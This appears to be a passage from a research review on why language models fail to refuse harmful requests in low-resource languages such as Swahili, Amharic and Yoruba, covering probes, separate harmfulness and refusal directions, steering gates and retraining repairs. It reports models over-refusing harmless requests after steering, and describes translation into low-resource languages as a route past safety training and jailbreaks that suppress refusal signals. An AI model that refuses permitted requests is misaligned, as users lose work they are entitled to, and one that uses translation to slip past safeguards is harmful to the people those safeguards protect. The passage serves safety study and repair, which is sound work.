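Aziz and colleagues also measured the refusal gap on easy requests. A crude signal for dangerous topics is enough to tell AdvBench requests from everyday instructions, without any fine judgement about aims. Weak recognition of subtle harm therefore can't explain why Qwen answers blatant requests in Amharic, which the easy probe could still tell apart from harmless ones. Miscalibrated refusal, or a routing failure, remains a good explanation for these cases, provided the probe detects something about danger rather than the presence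 of a full stop.

The miscalibration reading is also better supported outside the lowest tier. Hard-negative AUROCs in the six high- and medium-resource languages are between 0.931 and 0.995, but Qwen and Llama already refuse fewer harmful requests in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The representation in these languages seems good enough to support better refusals than the models produce.

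In Swahili, Telugu and Amharic, testing with harmless requests that look harmful matters most for judging what a new refusal threshold could achieve. If the model can only crudely detect dangerous topics, lowering the threshold would make it refuse more of the blatantly harmful requests, but also more of the innocent questions about killing weeds or computer programs. Tests with everyday instructions would not reveal these mistaken refusals.

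There seems to be no published reply to Balani and Panda's September 2026 paper. The October version of Aziz and colleagues' paper doesn't cite it, and its main experiments still use easy negatives. Its narrower claim about a complete absence of harm information is compatible with everything Balani and Panda found. But the claim in its title, that these are failures of action and not of representation, needs a test with hard negatives in the low-resource languages.

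## Can the model register harm without passing it on to refusal?

In English, a model can register harm without passing it on to refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that changing one doesn't have the same effect as changing the other. It is less clear whether a failure to connect the two explains the missed refusals in languages such as Swahili and Amharic.

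### Separate directions for harm and refusal

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these tokens are missing. The request is the same either way, so models seem to form their refusal while processing these tokens.

They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. Harmful requests that the model had answered lay closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request, but these same requests lay closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model had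 wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the request and to the refused cluster at the end of the template.

The differences between clusters at the two positions give a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions should push the answer in opposite ways. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their examples show the pattern:

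| The user wants to make | Answer without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction passes this test. Adding it to the cake question changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas a direction that only promoted refusal would have left the answer at "No".

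The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake request as a sign that the model still judges it harmless. But the same direction turns "Certainly" into "No" for the bomb request, so it may promote the word "No" regardless of how the model judges the request. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may elicit words of refusal without representing a decision to decline.

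Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its reply. A translated request might resemble either kind of jailbreak, so these results don't establish what happens in Swahili.

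They do affect how to interpret the probes in other languages. Aziz and colleagues, like Balani and Panda, took activations from the end of the prompt, so a low AUROC in either study could come from a routing failure or a representation failure.

### Matched requests in 18 languages

Ifebi and colleagues measured harm and refusal signals separately in 18 languages. They started with 385 harmful AdvBench requests and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful phrases. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group became a request for a letter encouraging peace and support. Human reviewers checked that the structure and length stayed the same, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. The benchmark also includes requests that mix languages or scripts, but the results below are for plain translations.

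The languages form four tiers. The top tier contains English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and the second contains Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese. The third contains Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, and the lowest contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. These tiers differ somewhat from those based on Common Crawl, which put Swahili in the lowest group.

Matching the harmful and harmless requests removes most clues in length and sentence form, but not those in vocabulary. "Inciting violence" appears only in the harmful version of the letter request, so a classifier could succeed by learning such phrases. These harmless requests are therefore a harder test than everyday instructions but an easier one than XSTest, whose safe questions use the vocabulary of unsafe ones.

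Ifebi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. In Swahili, Qwen complied with 96% of the harmful requests and Aya with 95%. In Yoruba, Llama complied with all of them and Qwen with 75%.

In the upper three tiers, in-language probes trained at every layer had an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in all three models. AUROC fell in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers.

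The Swahili result is the most interesting because the probe does well even though the models refuse almost nothing. The probe reads the end of the prompt, where it could detect a coming refusal, but it must also be picking up some other difference between harmful and harmless requests. Qwen refuses only 4% of the harmful Swahili requests. Even if it refused none of the harmless ones, a probe that detected only coming refusals would have an AUROC of 0.52, because it would rank the 4% correctly and the rest at random.

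To see whether this information reaches refusal, Ifebi and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along a shared refusal direction. They made this direction by adjusting the English refusal direction to widen the gap in English and, on average, in the other languages. In English the gap was 9.7 in Qwen, 6.1 in Aya and 2.8 in Llama. The average for the other languages was 5.3, 3.8 and 0.75, respectively. For Swahili, the gap was close to zero in all three models.

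If routing fails, an in-language probe should succeed even though there is almost no gap along the refusal direction. This pattern also suggests why Balani and Panda's English probe for hard negatives transferred badly to Swahili, where the information may lie along a different direction.

However, an in-language probe can learn words instead of harm. AdvBench has many similar requests, so a probe trained on Swahili could learn which Swahili phrases belong to the harmful versions. It would then succeed even if the model had never connected those phrases with danger, which would be a representation failure. The high scores in early layers make this more plausible, because the model has done little processing of a request's meaning at that stage. A classifier trained only on the Swahili text would show how well harmful requests can be identified from the words alone, but Ifebi and colleagues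 report no such control.

For Yoruba and Zulu, near-chance probe accuracy suggests that the model fails to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. But if accuracy drops to near chance only in the late layers, the model may represent the difference in earlier layers and then lose it.

The pairing could also lower the scores. Suppose a probe is trained on the harmless version of a request and tested on the harmful one. If the model represents the two almost identically, the probe will tend to label the harmful request harmless. This can push the AUROC towards chance, or even below it, when some information about harm is still present. Keeping both versions of each request in the same fold would prevent this, but the paper doesn't report whether its cross-validation did so.

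### Near-right angles and a fixed cut-off

Ifebi and colleagues also asked whether the probes in different languages rely on the same directions. They combined the weights of each language's probes into a small subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) and measured the smallest angle between that subspace and the English one. The angle is 0° if the two subspaces share a direction and 90° if they are entirely perpendicular. It was between 40° and 65° in the top tier, depending on the model, and about 85° to 90° in the lowest tier.

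The large angles, which the paper presents as the reason that harm fails to trigger refusal, are weaker evidence than they look. Activations in these models have about 4,000 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always within 2° of a right angle. A Yoruba probe that has found no signal has roughly random weights, so an angle near 90° adds little to what the probe's poor AUROC already shows.

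A probe's weights are a noisy guide even when the probe works. The probes for high-resource languages differ from the English ones by 40° or more, even though models refuse reliably in French and German. Two English probes trained on different halves of the data might also differ by a large angle, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the angle is due to language. Differences between averages are usually more stable than the weights of a probe fitted in thousands of dimensions. Kompella and Mahajan used such differences in Sarvam-30B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.90, an angle of only 26°.

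Ifebi and colleagues then sorted the failures in each language and layer into three classes. A failure is "upstream" if the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal, "downstream" if the model represents harm but the refusal signal is suppressed, and "mixed" if both signals are weak. Most failures were mixed, a few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too little input.

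This classification uses the same refusal-signal threshold, 0.95, for every model and layer, even though the signal's scale varies widely. Along the shared refusal direction, 0.95 is 10% of the gap between harmful and harmless English requests in Qwen, 16% in Aya and 34% in Llama. The scale also changes with depth. In Sarvam-30B, the difference between refused and answered cases grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. A fixed threshold could therefore be too strict in one layer and too lenient in another.

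A better threshold would be the score, for each model and layer, that best separates the English requests the model refuses from those it answers. Until someone repeats the analysis with that threshold, the absence of downstream failures shows very little. The "mixed" class also has more than one possible explanation, since either a calibration failure or a routing failure can leave a refusal signal below the threshold.

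The comparison between languages gives no clearer answer. If harm feeds into refusal in the same way in every language, languages with a stronger harm signal at the end of the request should have a stronger refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Qwen fits this prediction, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlation is strongly negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). Ifebi and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational and leave direct causal tests to future work.

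### How much of the English signal remains in four African languages?

Oppong and colleagues make a similar argument for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, extends Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions for testing safeguards. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote them as people in their communities would naturally phrase them. LoDNA therefore has a literal and a localised version of each request, which helps test whether unfamiliar cultural wording causes the failures.

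The researchers took the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for safe ones, in English and in each African language. If *e* is the English difference and *a* the difference in the other language, the retained signal is

*R* = (*e* · *a*) / (*e* · *e*)

A value of 100% means that the gap along the English direction is as large as in English. The value equals the cosine similarity of *a* and *e* multiplied by the length of *a* relative to *e*. The paper doesn't report the relative lengths, but dividing the published retained signals by the published cosines gives them. The table shows both for the literal translations at layer 16.

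| Retained signal / relative length of the difference | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 29% | −7.4% / 51% | −1.2% / 28% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / 37% | −1.6% / 57% | 1.0% / 30% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / 50% | 27.3% / 59% | −1.1% / 49% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 48% | 5.8% / 48% | 8.6% / 60% |

The difference between harmful and safe requests is still present in these languages, at 28% to 60% of its length in English. Most of the signal is lost because the difference points in another direction than it does in English. If the directions had matched, 28% to 60% of the signal would have been retained.

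Localising the requests makes little difference. For Swahili in Llama, the retained signal is 27.3% for the literal requests and 27.7% for the localised ones. In every language and model, the difference vectors for the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Oppong and colleagues suggest from this that the models encode the concepts but don't route them to the safety mechanism. But high similarity shows only that the two versions have similar activations, which could be true even if the model recognised harm in neither. Some of the similarity is also automatic, because the researchers subtract the same safe average from both.

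Their examples don't clearly show that the model understood the requests either. In one, Mistral offers in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, and the main text says the model clearly understood the request. But the note beneath the same example says Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

To connect the activations with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues added up the probabilities that a model would produce standard refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The total averaged 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones. These figures aren't refusal rates, since a model can refuse in many other words. For Swahili the average was about 0.2%. Aziz and colleagues, who used different requests and judged complete replies, found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama 38.6%. Oppong and colleagues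 give no English figure.

### Why can other studies find a high AUROC in the same languages?

The high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda found with easy negatives seem incompatible with a retained signal near zero.

A smaller spread of scores, as in Language A, could explain part of the difference. Suppose harmful English requests score 10 on average and harmless ones 0, with a spread of 2. If the gap in another language is 1, the retained signal is 10%. The AUROC in that language is 0.64 if the spread is still 2, but 0.96 if the spread shrinks to 0.4.

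Where the retained signal is negative, however, a smaller spread makes the ranking worse.

The choice of layer may matter in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16, but it is an unlikely explanation for Qwen, where the two groups used layers 15 and 16. Aziz and colleagues also pooled ten languages to find their direction, but Balani and Panda used only English and still found good separation.

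The safe requests are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same English requests into every language, as did Balani and Panda. But Oppong and colleagues took their safe examples from a different source in almost every language. The English ones come from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the Amharic ones from an Amharic version of the Aya collection of instructions. Only Hausa and Swahili share a source, the main Aya dataset. The difference between the harmful and safe examples therefore includes differences in topic, style and sentence type, and these vary between languages.

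Suppose harm contributes 1 unit to the English difference, and the contrast between the two sources contributes 3 units in a perpendicular direction. The squared length of the difference is 1² + 3² = 10. Suppose also that a model represents harm in Amharic exactly as in English, but the safe Amharic requests come from another source, so the contrast between sources contributes 3 units in an unrelated direction. Only the harm component matches, so the retained signal is 1/10, or 10%, even though the model represents harm equally well in both languages.

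A study with unrelated safe examples may underestimate how much of the harm signal carries over between languages. Translating the same requests into every language can cause the opposite error if the safe requests are easy negatives. If the model doesn't register harm in Amharic at all, but the contrast between the sources survives translation, the retained signal is still 9/10, or 90%, and the AUROC can also be high.

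Oppong and colleagues could test this by pairing each LoDNA request with a harmless version and translating both. They could also report how well harmful and harmless requests separate within each language. In Mistral, their English probes showed raised confidence that harmful Swahili requests were unsafe, despite the negative cosine. But without the confidence for safe Swahili requests, we can't tell whether the probes detected harm or responded to Swahili in general.

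The models' tokenizers also split Amharic words into many pieces, and the models often replied with corrupted script or words that don't exist. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this probably distorts the activations before any routing to refusal could happen. They describe the whole study as observational, so its low retained signals are compatible with a routing failure but don't demonstrate one.

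### Where could the signal get lost?

Kompella and Mahajan provide causal evidence about how detecting harm leads to refusal. They derived a refusal direction by comparing cases in which Sarvam-30B refused with cases in which it complied, and found that it was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. They argue that the language gap arises between detecting harm and refusing.

Nearly perpendicular harm and refusal directions aren't a fault in themselves, however. English has the strongest harm signal, yet the cosine similarity between its two directions at layer 11 is only 0.04, compared with 0.06 in Hindi and 0.15 in Tamil. Zhao and colleagues found a similarly low value in Llama 2. A working model seems to convert the harm signal into refusal through later computation, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. The large angles that Ifebi and colleagues measured therefore can't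 show that this conversion has failed.

Steering tests more directly whether the model converts recognized harm into refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network, the signal for a refusal word rose at that layer but faded within about two layers, and the word was no more likely at the output than before. The selective refusals described earlier appeared only when they added the direction again for every token of the response. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may build up a refusal over many tokens.

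This result is evidence that information about harm can still reach refusal in Hindi and Tamil, because otherwise adding more of it wouldn't produce selective refusals. A weak harm signal, or a weak connection between that signal and refusal, would fit the result better than a complete break. The harm signal is weaker in the Indian languages than in English.

The connection looks worse for Amharic in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to flag harmful requests, and added the harmfulness direction to the model whenever a request was flagged. The classifier correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests, but Qwen still didn't refuse about 62% of those, or 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests. In Gemma, the corresponding figure across all six low-resource languages was 0.6% of all harmful requests. Something after the point of steering seems to work much less well in Qwen, although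 the judge also counted garbled replies as non-refusals.

The last stages of refusal may depend on the language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most closely associated with harm in each language. English shared five to seven of these experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, the last layer, which is about what chance would produce. The model may therefore use shared experts to recognise harm but different ones in each language to turn that recognition into a refusal. The evidence is correlational, and Kompella and Mahajan call this only a candidate mechanism.

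Kompella and Mahajan also found a part of the last layer that suppresses refusal. Halving its output restored 54% of the missed refusals, and the model refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. This result doesn't show whether the problem is routing or calibration, because weakening a part that suppresses refusal has much the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found further evidence that late processing depends on language. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that predict whether a response will be harmful and features that identify the language of the request. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, the two kinds of feature pointed in partly similar directions, with average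 cosine similarities of about 0.30 and 0.34. In Gemma, the values were between 0.08 and 0.13.

The overlap affected what the models wrote. Removing the five features most closely associated with harmful Hindi responses made all three models produce fewer such responses. Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their output in Hindi, but Gemma mostly kept writing in Hindi. In another experiment, the researchers replaced features for harmful Vietnamese responses with their Chinese counterparts and suppressed the features for harmless Vietnamese responses. The share of output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points for Qwen, 5 for Gemma and less than 1 for Llama.

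These features were chosen by how harmful the response was, so they may reflect what the model is about to write more than whether it has recognised harm. That makes them relevant to the later steps of refusal, where a routing failure would occur. Gemma, whose safety features are the least entangled with language, also refuses most reliably across languages in Aziz and colleagues' tests. With only three models, this could be a coincidence. The eight languages also don't include any of those in which refusal fails most often.

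## What does a successful repair reveal about the cause?

Researchers have raised refusal rates in low-resource languages in two broad ways. Some use the harm signal a model already has to steer it. Others retrain or edit the model to treat languages more alike. Both approaches work, so success alone doesn't show why refusal rates were low. We can learn more from how much data a repair needs, what it does to harmless requests, how well it transfers to new languages and which failures it leaves.

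### The few-shot gate

After finding that harmfulness scores drop in low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues built a "few-shot latent gate", a small classifier that decides how to steer the model for each request. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and describe every activation by its position in the ten-dimensional space that these directions span.
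2. Fit a logistic regression, which turns those ten numbers into one score. The training data are requests in the high-resource languages and, optionally, 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
3. Choose a threshold for the score on the same data.
4. If a new request scores above the threshold, add λ times the pooled harmfulness direction while the model responds. Otherwise, remove that direction.

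The dose λ is the same for every target language. It is the upper quartile of the harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of the harmless ones, so it is larger than the typical gap between the two.

| Selectivity (points) | High-resource languages, no gate | Low-resource languages, no gate | Gate without target-language examples | Gate with 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
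| Gemma-2-9B | 92.8 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 86.8 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Two earlier steering methods did much worse with the same data. CAST, which steers only when an activation resembles those of harmful requests, reached an average selectivity of 33.6. AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of steering to each request, reached 6.8 and made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests. All three methods had access to the same activations, so a failed repair doesn't prove that the information is missing.

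Qwen and Gemma got most of the gain without any examples in the target language. A threshold set on English, German and the other high-resource languages worked fairly well, so the gate must help these models mainly by acting on what the classifier detects. Llama got worse without target-language examples, probably because the gate removes the harmfulness direction when the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, which can undo a refusal the model would otherwise have made. 64 labelled requests were enough to reverse the drop.

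A model could hardly learn to understand Khmer, or to recognise harm in it, from so little data. The gate's success is therefore good evidence that the activations already contain information that can be used to tell at least these harmful requests from everyday instructions. But even with target-language examples, the gate closes only about 60% of the refusal gap with high-resource languages in Gemma, 39% in Qwen and 26% in Llama. If miscalibration were the only cause, the gate should close the whole gap.

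The gate also doesn't test whether the model's own threshold is in the wrong place, because it bypasses the model's decision. In Language D from the earlier example, the fault is entirely one of routing, since none of the information about harm reaches the component that controls refusal. A one-direction version of the gate, with its threshold midway between the two averages and its dose set by the rule above, would still succeed, making the model refuse 88% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, up from 2.3% of each.

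### Failures that remain after steering

The model may fail to refuse a harmful request because the classifier misses it, or because steering doesn't produce a refusal after the classifier flags it.

| With 32 target-language examples of each kind | Harmful requests not refused | Of these, missed by the classifier | Of these, flagged and steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
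| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier or threshold could fix nearly all the remaining failures in Gemma but only about a third in Qwen, because Qwen's classifier had already flagged the rest.

The failures after steering are hard to reconcile with a pure threshold account. With the English scores and the refusal threshold of 2 from the worked example, steering would add 5.35 to a flagged request's score. The request would stay below the threshold only if its score started below −3.35, which is lower than the score of practically any harmless request in English. The model would therefore refuse essentially every flagged request in all three of the example's low-resource languages. But after steering, Qwen still didn't refuse about 30% of the harmful requests that the gate flagged across the six low-resource languages.

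As in the earlier steering experiments, weak recognition of harm can't easily explain these failures, because the gate supplies the signal and the problem occurs after the point where the gate acts.

The mix of remaining failures also varies within a single model. In Qwen, 77% of those in Amharic occurred despite steering, while 89% of those in Burmese were requests that the classifier had missed. A single diagnosis for Qwen in low-resource languages would therefore be wrong for one of these two languages.

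Aziz and colleagues steered the models on every harmful request in IndoSafety, the benchmark in Indonesian and related languages, regardless of the classifier's output. Gemma refused 92.7% of the requests, Qwen 71.5% and Llama 62.4%. These rates show how much perfect detection could achieve, and steering only when the classifier detected harm came within four points of them in each model. Better detection would therefore add little for Qwen and Llama, which need a stronger or different intervention.

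### Making languages look alike inside the model

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) offers a rival diagnosis, that models represent harmful requests in low-resource languages too close to harmless ones. The shortfall in separation compared with English, which the paper calls the margin gap, correlates strongly with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response. The paper's proposed training method, SMO, uses each example's margin gap as a training signal. It cut attack success in low-resource languages to near zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

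The correlation doesn't rule out a calibration failure. In the worked example, Languages A and B both have a smaller distance between the averages and more missed refusals than English, even though Language A's scores rank requests as well as English scores do. Distinguishing A from B requires measuring that distance relative to the spread of the scores.

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the representation more directly. They trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely, using only English responses. They also added a "consistency loss", which penalises the model when translations of the same prompt produce activations that point in different directions.

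For each prompt, the method takes the activation at the last token in each of ten languages, applies a learned linear map and scales the results to length one. It then computes the singular values *q*₁, *q*₂, ... of the ten vectors, in descending order. These measure how far the set of vectors extends along a series of perpendicular directions. The loss is

*L* = −log [ exp(*q*₁/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ⱼ/*T*) ]

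where *T* controls how sharply the loss favours the largest value. With only two languages and perpendicular vectors, both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the vectors are parallel, the values are 1.41 and 0, and with *T* = 0.2 the loss is nearly zero.

In Qwen2.5-7B, DPO in English raised the share of safe responses in Swahili only from 6.1% to 7.2%. Adding the consistency loss raised it to 92.8%. The average over the ten languages rose from 59.6% to 66.4% with DPO alone and to 95.9% with the consistency loss added. Adding the loss required translated prompts but no responses in the other languages.

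The loss may have made Qwen refuse more often in Swahili without correcting a bad representation of the language. The researchers applied it at the final layer, where the activation at the last prompt token determines how the reply begins, so pulling the Swahili activation towards the English one may simply copy the start of an English refusal. Their examples fit this reading, since the retrained model often replies in English to prompts in low-resource languages. The safe rate also stayed at 96.6% when they corrupted 30% of the training translations, while scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 52.7 to 45.8. Better recognition of harm in Swahili would probably have depended more on accurate translations.

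A repair can also change a model's internal representations without targeting them. *MPO* (2025) describes a method that trains on responses so that the model prefers safe ones over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as in a dominant one such as English. After this training, the model's representations of safe and unsafe responses in Swahili were also more clearly separated. Greater separation after training therefore doesn't show that poor separation was the original fault.

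Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, argue more directly that a weak signal is not the whole cause. They identified "safety neurons", units whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful responses in several languages, but by very different amounts. High-resource languages shared many of these neurons with English, and low-resource languages shared fewer. They argue that amplification fails where a language relies on other neurons, because it strengthens a pattern that is already wrong.

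Their repair edits the weights feeding into the safety neurons so that harmful requests in other languages produce the English pattern of activity. If *X* holds the inputs to those neurons for harmful requests, *X*₀ the inputs for harmless ones and *D* the missing activity, the edit Δ minimises

‖*X*Δ − *D*‖² + γ‖*X*₀Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The first term closes the gap to English, the second discourages changes to how the model handles harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. Here λ is a penalty weight, not a steering dose. Restricting Δ to a few directions makes it possible to compute the solution in one pass, without training.

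On a set of 313 harmful requests, the edit cut Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe responses from 98 to 60 in Bengali, from 48 to 24 in Hebrew, and from 16 to 3 in English. The proportional drop was largest in English. If the edit only corrected a mismatch with English, the English results should have barely changed, so some of the benefit probably comes from a general increase in refusal. In two small Llama models, unsafe responses in Hebrew rose slightly, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46.

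### How far does safety training in a few languages spread?

Training in English can't teach a model to understand Slovenian, so if it restores refusals in Slovenian, the model must already represent much of the harm in Slovenian requests in a form the training can use.

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested this with RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models from which others had removed the refusal direction. These models failed about equally often in every tier, so differences after training show how well refusal spreads. They then used DPO to restore refusal, training on either 2,889 English examples or 2,889 examples in each of the 12 languages.

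| Attack success (%) | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Trained on English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Trained on all 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English examples alone eliminated 94% of the failures in the lower-resource languages for the small model and 87% for the large one, which is strong evidence against a general representation failure in these languages. But the six lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, and Aziz and colleagues place Polish in their high-resource tier, so we can infer little about Amharic from this result.

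After English-only training, the 70B model had an attack success rate of 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. The 12-language dataset had twelve times as many examples, so its size may account for some of the difference. In the 8B model, English-only training did better than training on all 12 languages, perhaps because that model often stopped replying in the language of the request. The paper's conclusion that English-only training is insufficient therefore holds more clearly for the 70B model.

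Latvian examples were less useful than English ones, even for reducing attacks in Latvian. After training on Latvian alone, the 8B model had an attack success rate of 8.1% in Latvian and 35% in English. After training on English alone, the rates were 6.2% in Latvian and 0.9% in English. Either the Latvian examples were worse, or the model learns less from safety training in a language it represents less well, as Shen and colleagues argued about Hausa and Igbo.

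Swahili is a harder case, and the two models differ on it. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean only. One of their comparison methods was KTO, which trains a model on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. The table averages their results on two sets of harmful requests.

| Attack success (%) | Llama, all ten languages | Llama, Swahili | Qwen, all ten languages | Qwen, Swahili |
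|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| LASA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 |

Most of Llama's average improvement came from ordinary safety training, which also more than halved its failures in Swahili. In Qwen, the same training barely helped in Swahili. That result alone could mean either that Qwen doesn't recognise harm in Swahili or that it does but doesn't connect it to refusal.

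LASA helps to separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues first find the layer where activations cluster most by meaning and least by language, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen. They then freeze the model's parameters and train a small classifier to detect harm at that layer, again using only English, Chinese and Korean. Finally, they fine-tune the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects harm, the model receives a sentence stating that the query is harmful and that it should refuse.

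This method resembles the few-shot gate, although it is often grouped with methods that reshape representations. It uses information already in the middle of the network and gives the model a new route, in words, from that information to refusal. It cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen in Swahili to 19%, compared with 65% after ordinary training. Much of Qwen's failure in Swahili therefore looks like a routing failure, as Ifebi and colleagues' work also suggested.

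Moving the classifier to the final layer in Llama raised average attack success from 2.8% to 8.0%, which is worse than KTO without any classifier. Information about harm that is shared across languages seems to be most accessible in the middle layers.

The failures that remain after LASA are concentrated in the languages the models understand least. Attack success was at most 4% in English, Chinese, Korean and Thai, but between 5% and 25% in Swahili and Bengali. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili also rose with general knowledge scores in Swahili and then levelled off. Yang and colleagues report a close fit (*R*² = 0.988), but their curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only a handful of models. The trend still suggests that weak comprehension limits how much improving the link between understanding and refusal can help.

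Bu and colleagues tested transfer to five languages left out of training: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. In Qwen, attack success fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with DPO and to 0.5% with the consistency loss. Since Qwen already did fairly well in these languages, the test doesn't show whether the method would help in an unseen language like Amharic.

### What happens to harmless requests?

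A repair can bring attack success down to zero by making the model refuse nearly everything. The clearest example is a method that steers every request, harmful or not. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, computed a direction *v* from harmful and harmless English requests and used it to set a minimum score α:

*h* → *h* + max(0, α − *h* · *v*) *v*

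The method adds exactly enough of the direction to bring a request that scores below α up to α, and leaves higher-scoring requests unchanged. It needs no retraining and no data in the target language. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting.

| Language | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% → 51% | 6% |
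| Igbo | 22% → 60% | 10% |
| Swahili | 2% → 13% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 1% → 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% → 55% | 50% |
| Arabic | 11% → 1% | 0% |

If refusal depended only on whether this score crossed a threshold, the model would refuse either all or none of the requests whose scores the method raises, because it raises them to the same value. Llama-3-8B came close to this, refusing 96% to 100% of harmless requests. In Hausa, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates. The result for Igala is different and, taken at face value, means that some other information about harm affects Qwen's response.

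That reading needs caution, because a manual check found that most of the smaller models' "refusals" were statements of uncertainty about the language. Llama-3.1-70B genuinely refused more often, and it gained 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. But Faruna didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests, so we can't tell whether those gains were limited to harmful ones.

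Faruna attributes the failure in Arabic to a direction that doesn't match the English one. The baseline makes this doubtful. Aziz and colleagues found that the same Qwen model refuses 82.5% of harmful requests in Arabic, compared with 11% in Faruna's baseline. The two studies used different requests, though, and Faruna's settings strongly penalised repeated words, which can distort a model's text. Wang and colleagues' finding that refusals in Arabic depend on the English direction also casts doubt on Faruna's explanation.

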